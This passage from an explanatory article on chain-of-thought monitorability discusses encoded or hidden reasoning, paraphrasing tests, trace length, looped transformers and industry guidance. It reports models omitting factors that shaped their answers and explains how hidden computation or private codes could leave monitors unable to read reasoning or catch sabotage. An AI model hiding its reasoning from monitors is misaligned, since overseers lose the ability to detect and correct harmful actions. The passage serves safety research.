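A program that writes out the sequence needs every earlier number to compute the next one, so the written numbers are used in the computation. But someone who saw only the list would not learn the rule. A program could also compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5 and 42. Or it could add 10 to every number when writing and subtract it when reading. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but anyone who took the list at face value would get every number wrong.

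Levy and colleagues conclude that the text of a chain of thought isn't a faithful explanation of what the model did. They cite studies in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others in which researchers trained models to give correct answers after irrelevant reasoning. In a milder example from the 2021 execution traces, most of one model's correct outputs followed a trace with mistakes.

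These studies prove that readers can't take the explanation for granted, not that it is always wrong. The Catalan program uses a code because its designer chose one, while a language model starts out with the ordinary meanings of words. Rewording the chain of thought is a reasonable test of whether the model still relies on those meanings, since paraphrasing would probably destroy a private code. According to Redwood Research, rewording can moderately reduce accuracy, but Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos suggest that current models can handle some forms of it after extra training.

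A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without fully explaining how the model reached its answer. For example, a monitor can detect sabotage that the text mentions, even if the text leaves out how the model did its arithmetic. An execution trace is useful for finding mistakes whether or not it describes what happened inside the model, because a reader can check every value by running the program.

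### Why the length of a trace shows little

The length of a trace is an unreliable measure of how much work the model did. Qwen3.5-9B kept reasoning long after its answer had stopped changing, while a model that folds 50 steps of a loop into each token covers 50,000 steps in a thousand tokens. A trace may also be short because the model found a shortcut, like the one for the binary counter.

If a model's written reasoning becomes a third shorter, a developer can't tell why from the token count alone. The model may have dropped repetition, in which case readers lose almost nothing, or it may have moved steps into its hidden states. Testing the model with its reasoning switched off helps to distinguish the two. If it now solves problems that it used to need written steps for, it is probably doing more of the work in its hidden states.

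Another approach is to judge the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether people can follow a chain of thought and whether it covers the reasoning the answer requires.

Pressure to be brief can make a model harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a test model for which this happened after training compressed its chain of thought. Further training that rewarded reasoning informative about the model's own output at least partly reversed the effect.

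### Weighing token costs against readable reasoning

Writing out steps takes many tokens, and for some problems the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the input. Hidden computation can be much faster where it works, as it was for LOTUS on school mathematics. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Running one layer several times takes as much arithmetic as running that many separate layers, so these savings have to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, which is to keep competitors from copying it.

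More hidden computation doesn't always make a model's reasoning less readable. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeating layers doesn't in itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a larger model could have the same effect. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once, so objecting to the loop but not to the deeper model would be inconsistent. DiffusionGemma also suggests that at least some hidden states can stay readable if developers design them to be readable and check that they are.

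The main worry is how easily the depth could grow. Making an ordinary transformer deeper makes training slower and more expensive, while deepening a looped one may only require changing a setting. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The incentives also favor hidden computation, because each saved token lowers the bill immediately, while the loss of readable reasoning may go unnoticed until a model does something harmful and nobody can find out why.

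The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else being equal, prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other methods offer similar insight. All else is rarely equal when hidden computation uses fewer tokens, so the advice is hard to apply without some idea of how much performance to give up for a readable chain of thought. Readability matters much more for agents that can act on other people's computers, where a monitor may have only seconds to stop them, than for the intermediate values of a bubble sort.

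For long routine computations, developers may be able to use fewer tokens and still keep the steps readable. A model that writes a short program and runs it in an interpreter avoids most of the tokens without needing extra depth, and people can read the program and log every step it executes.
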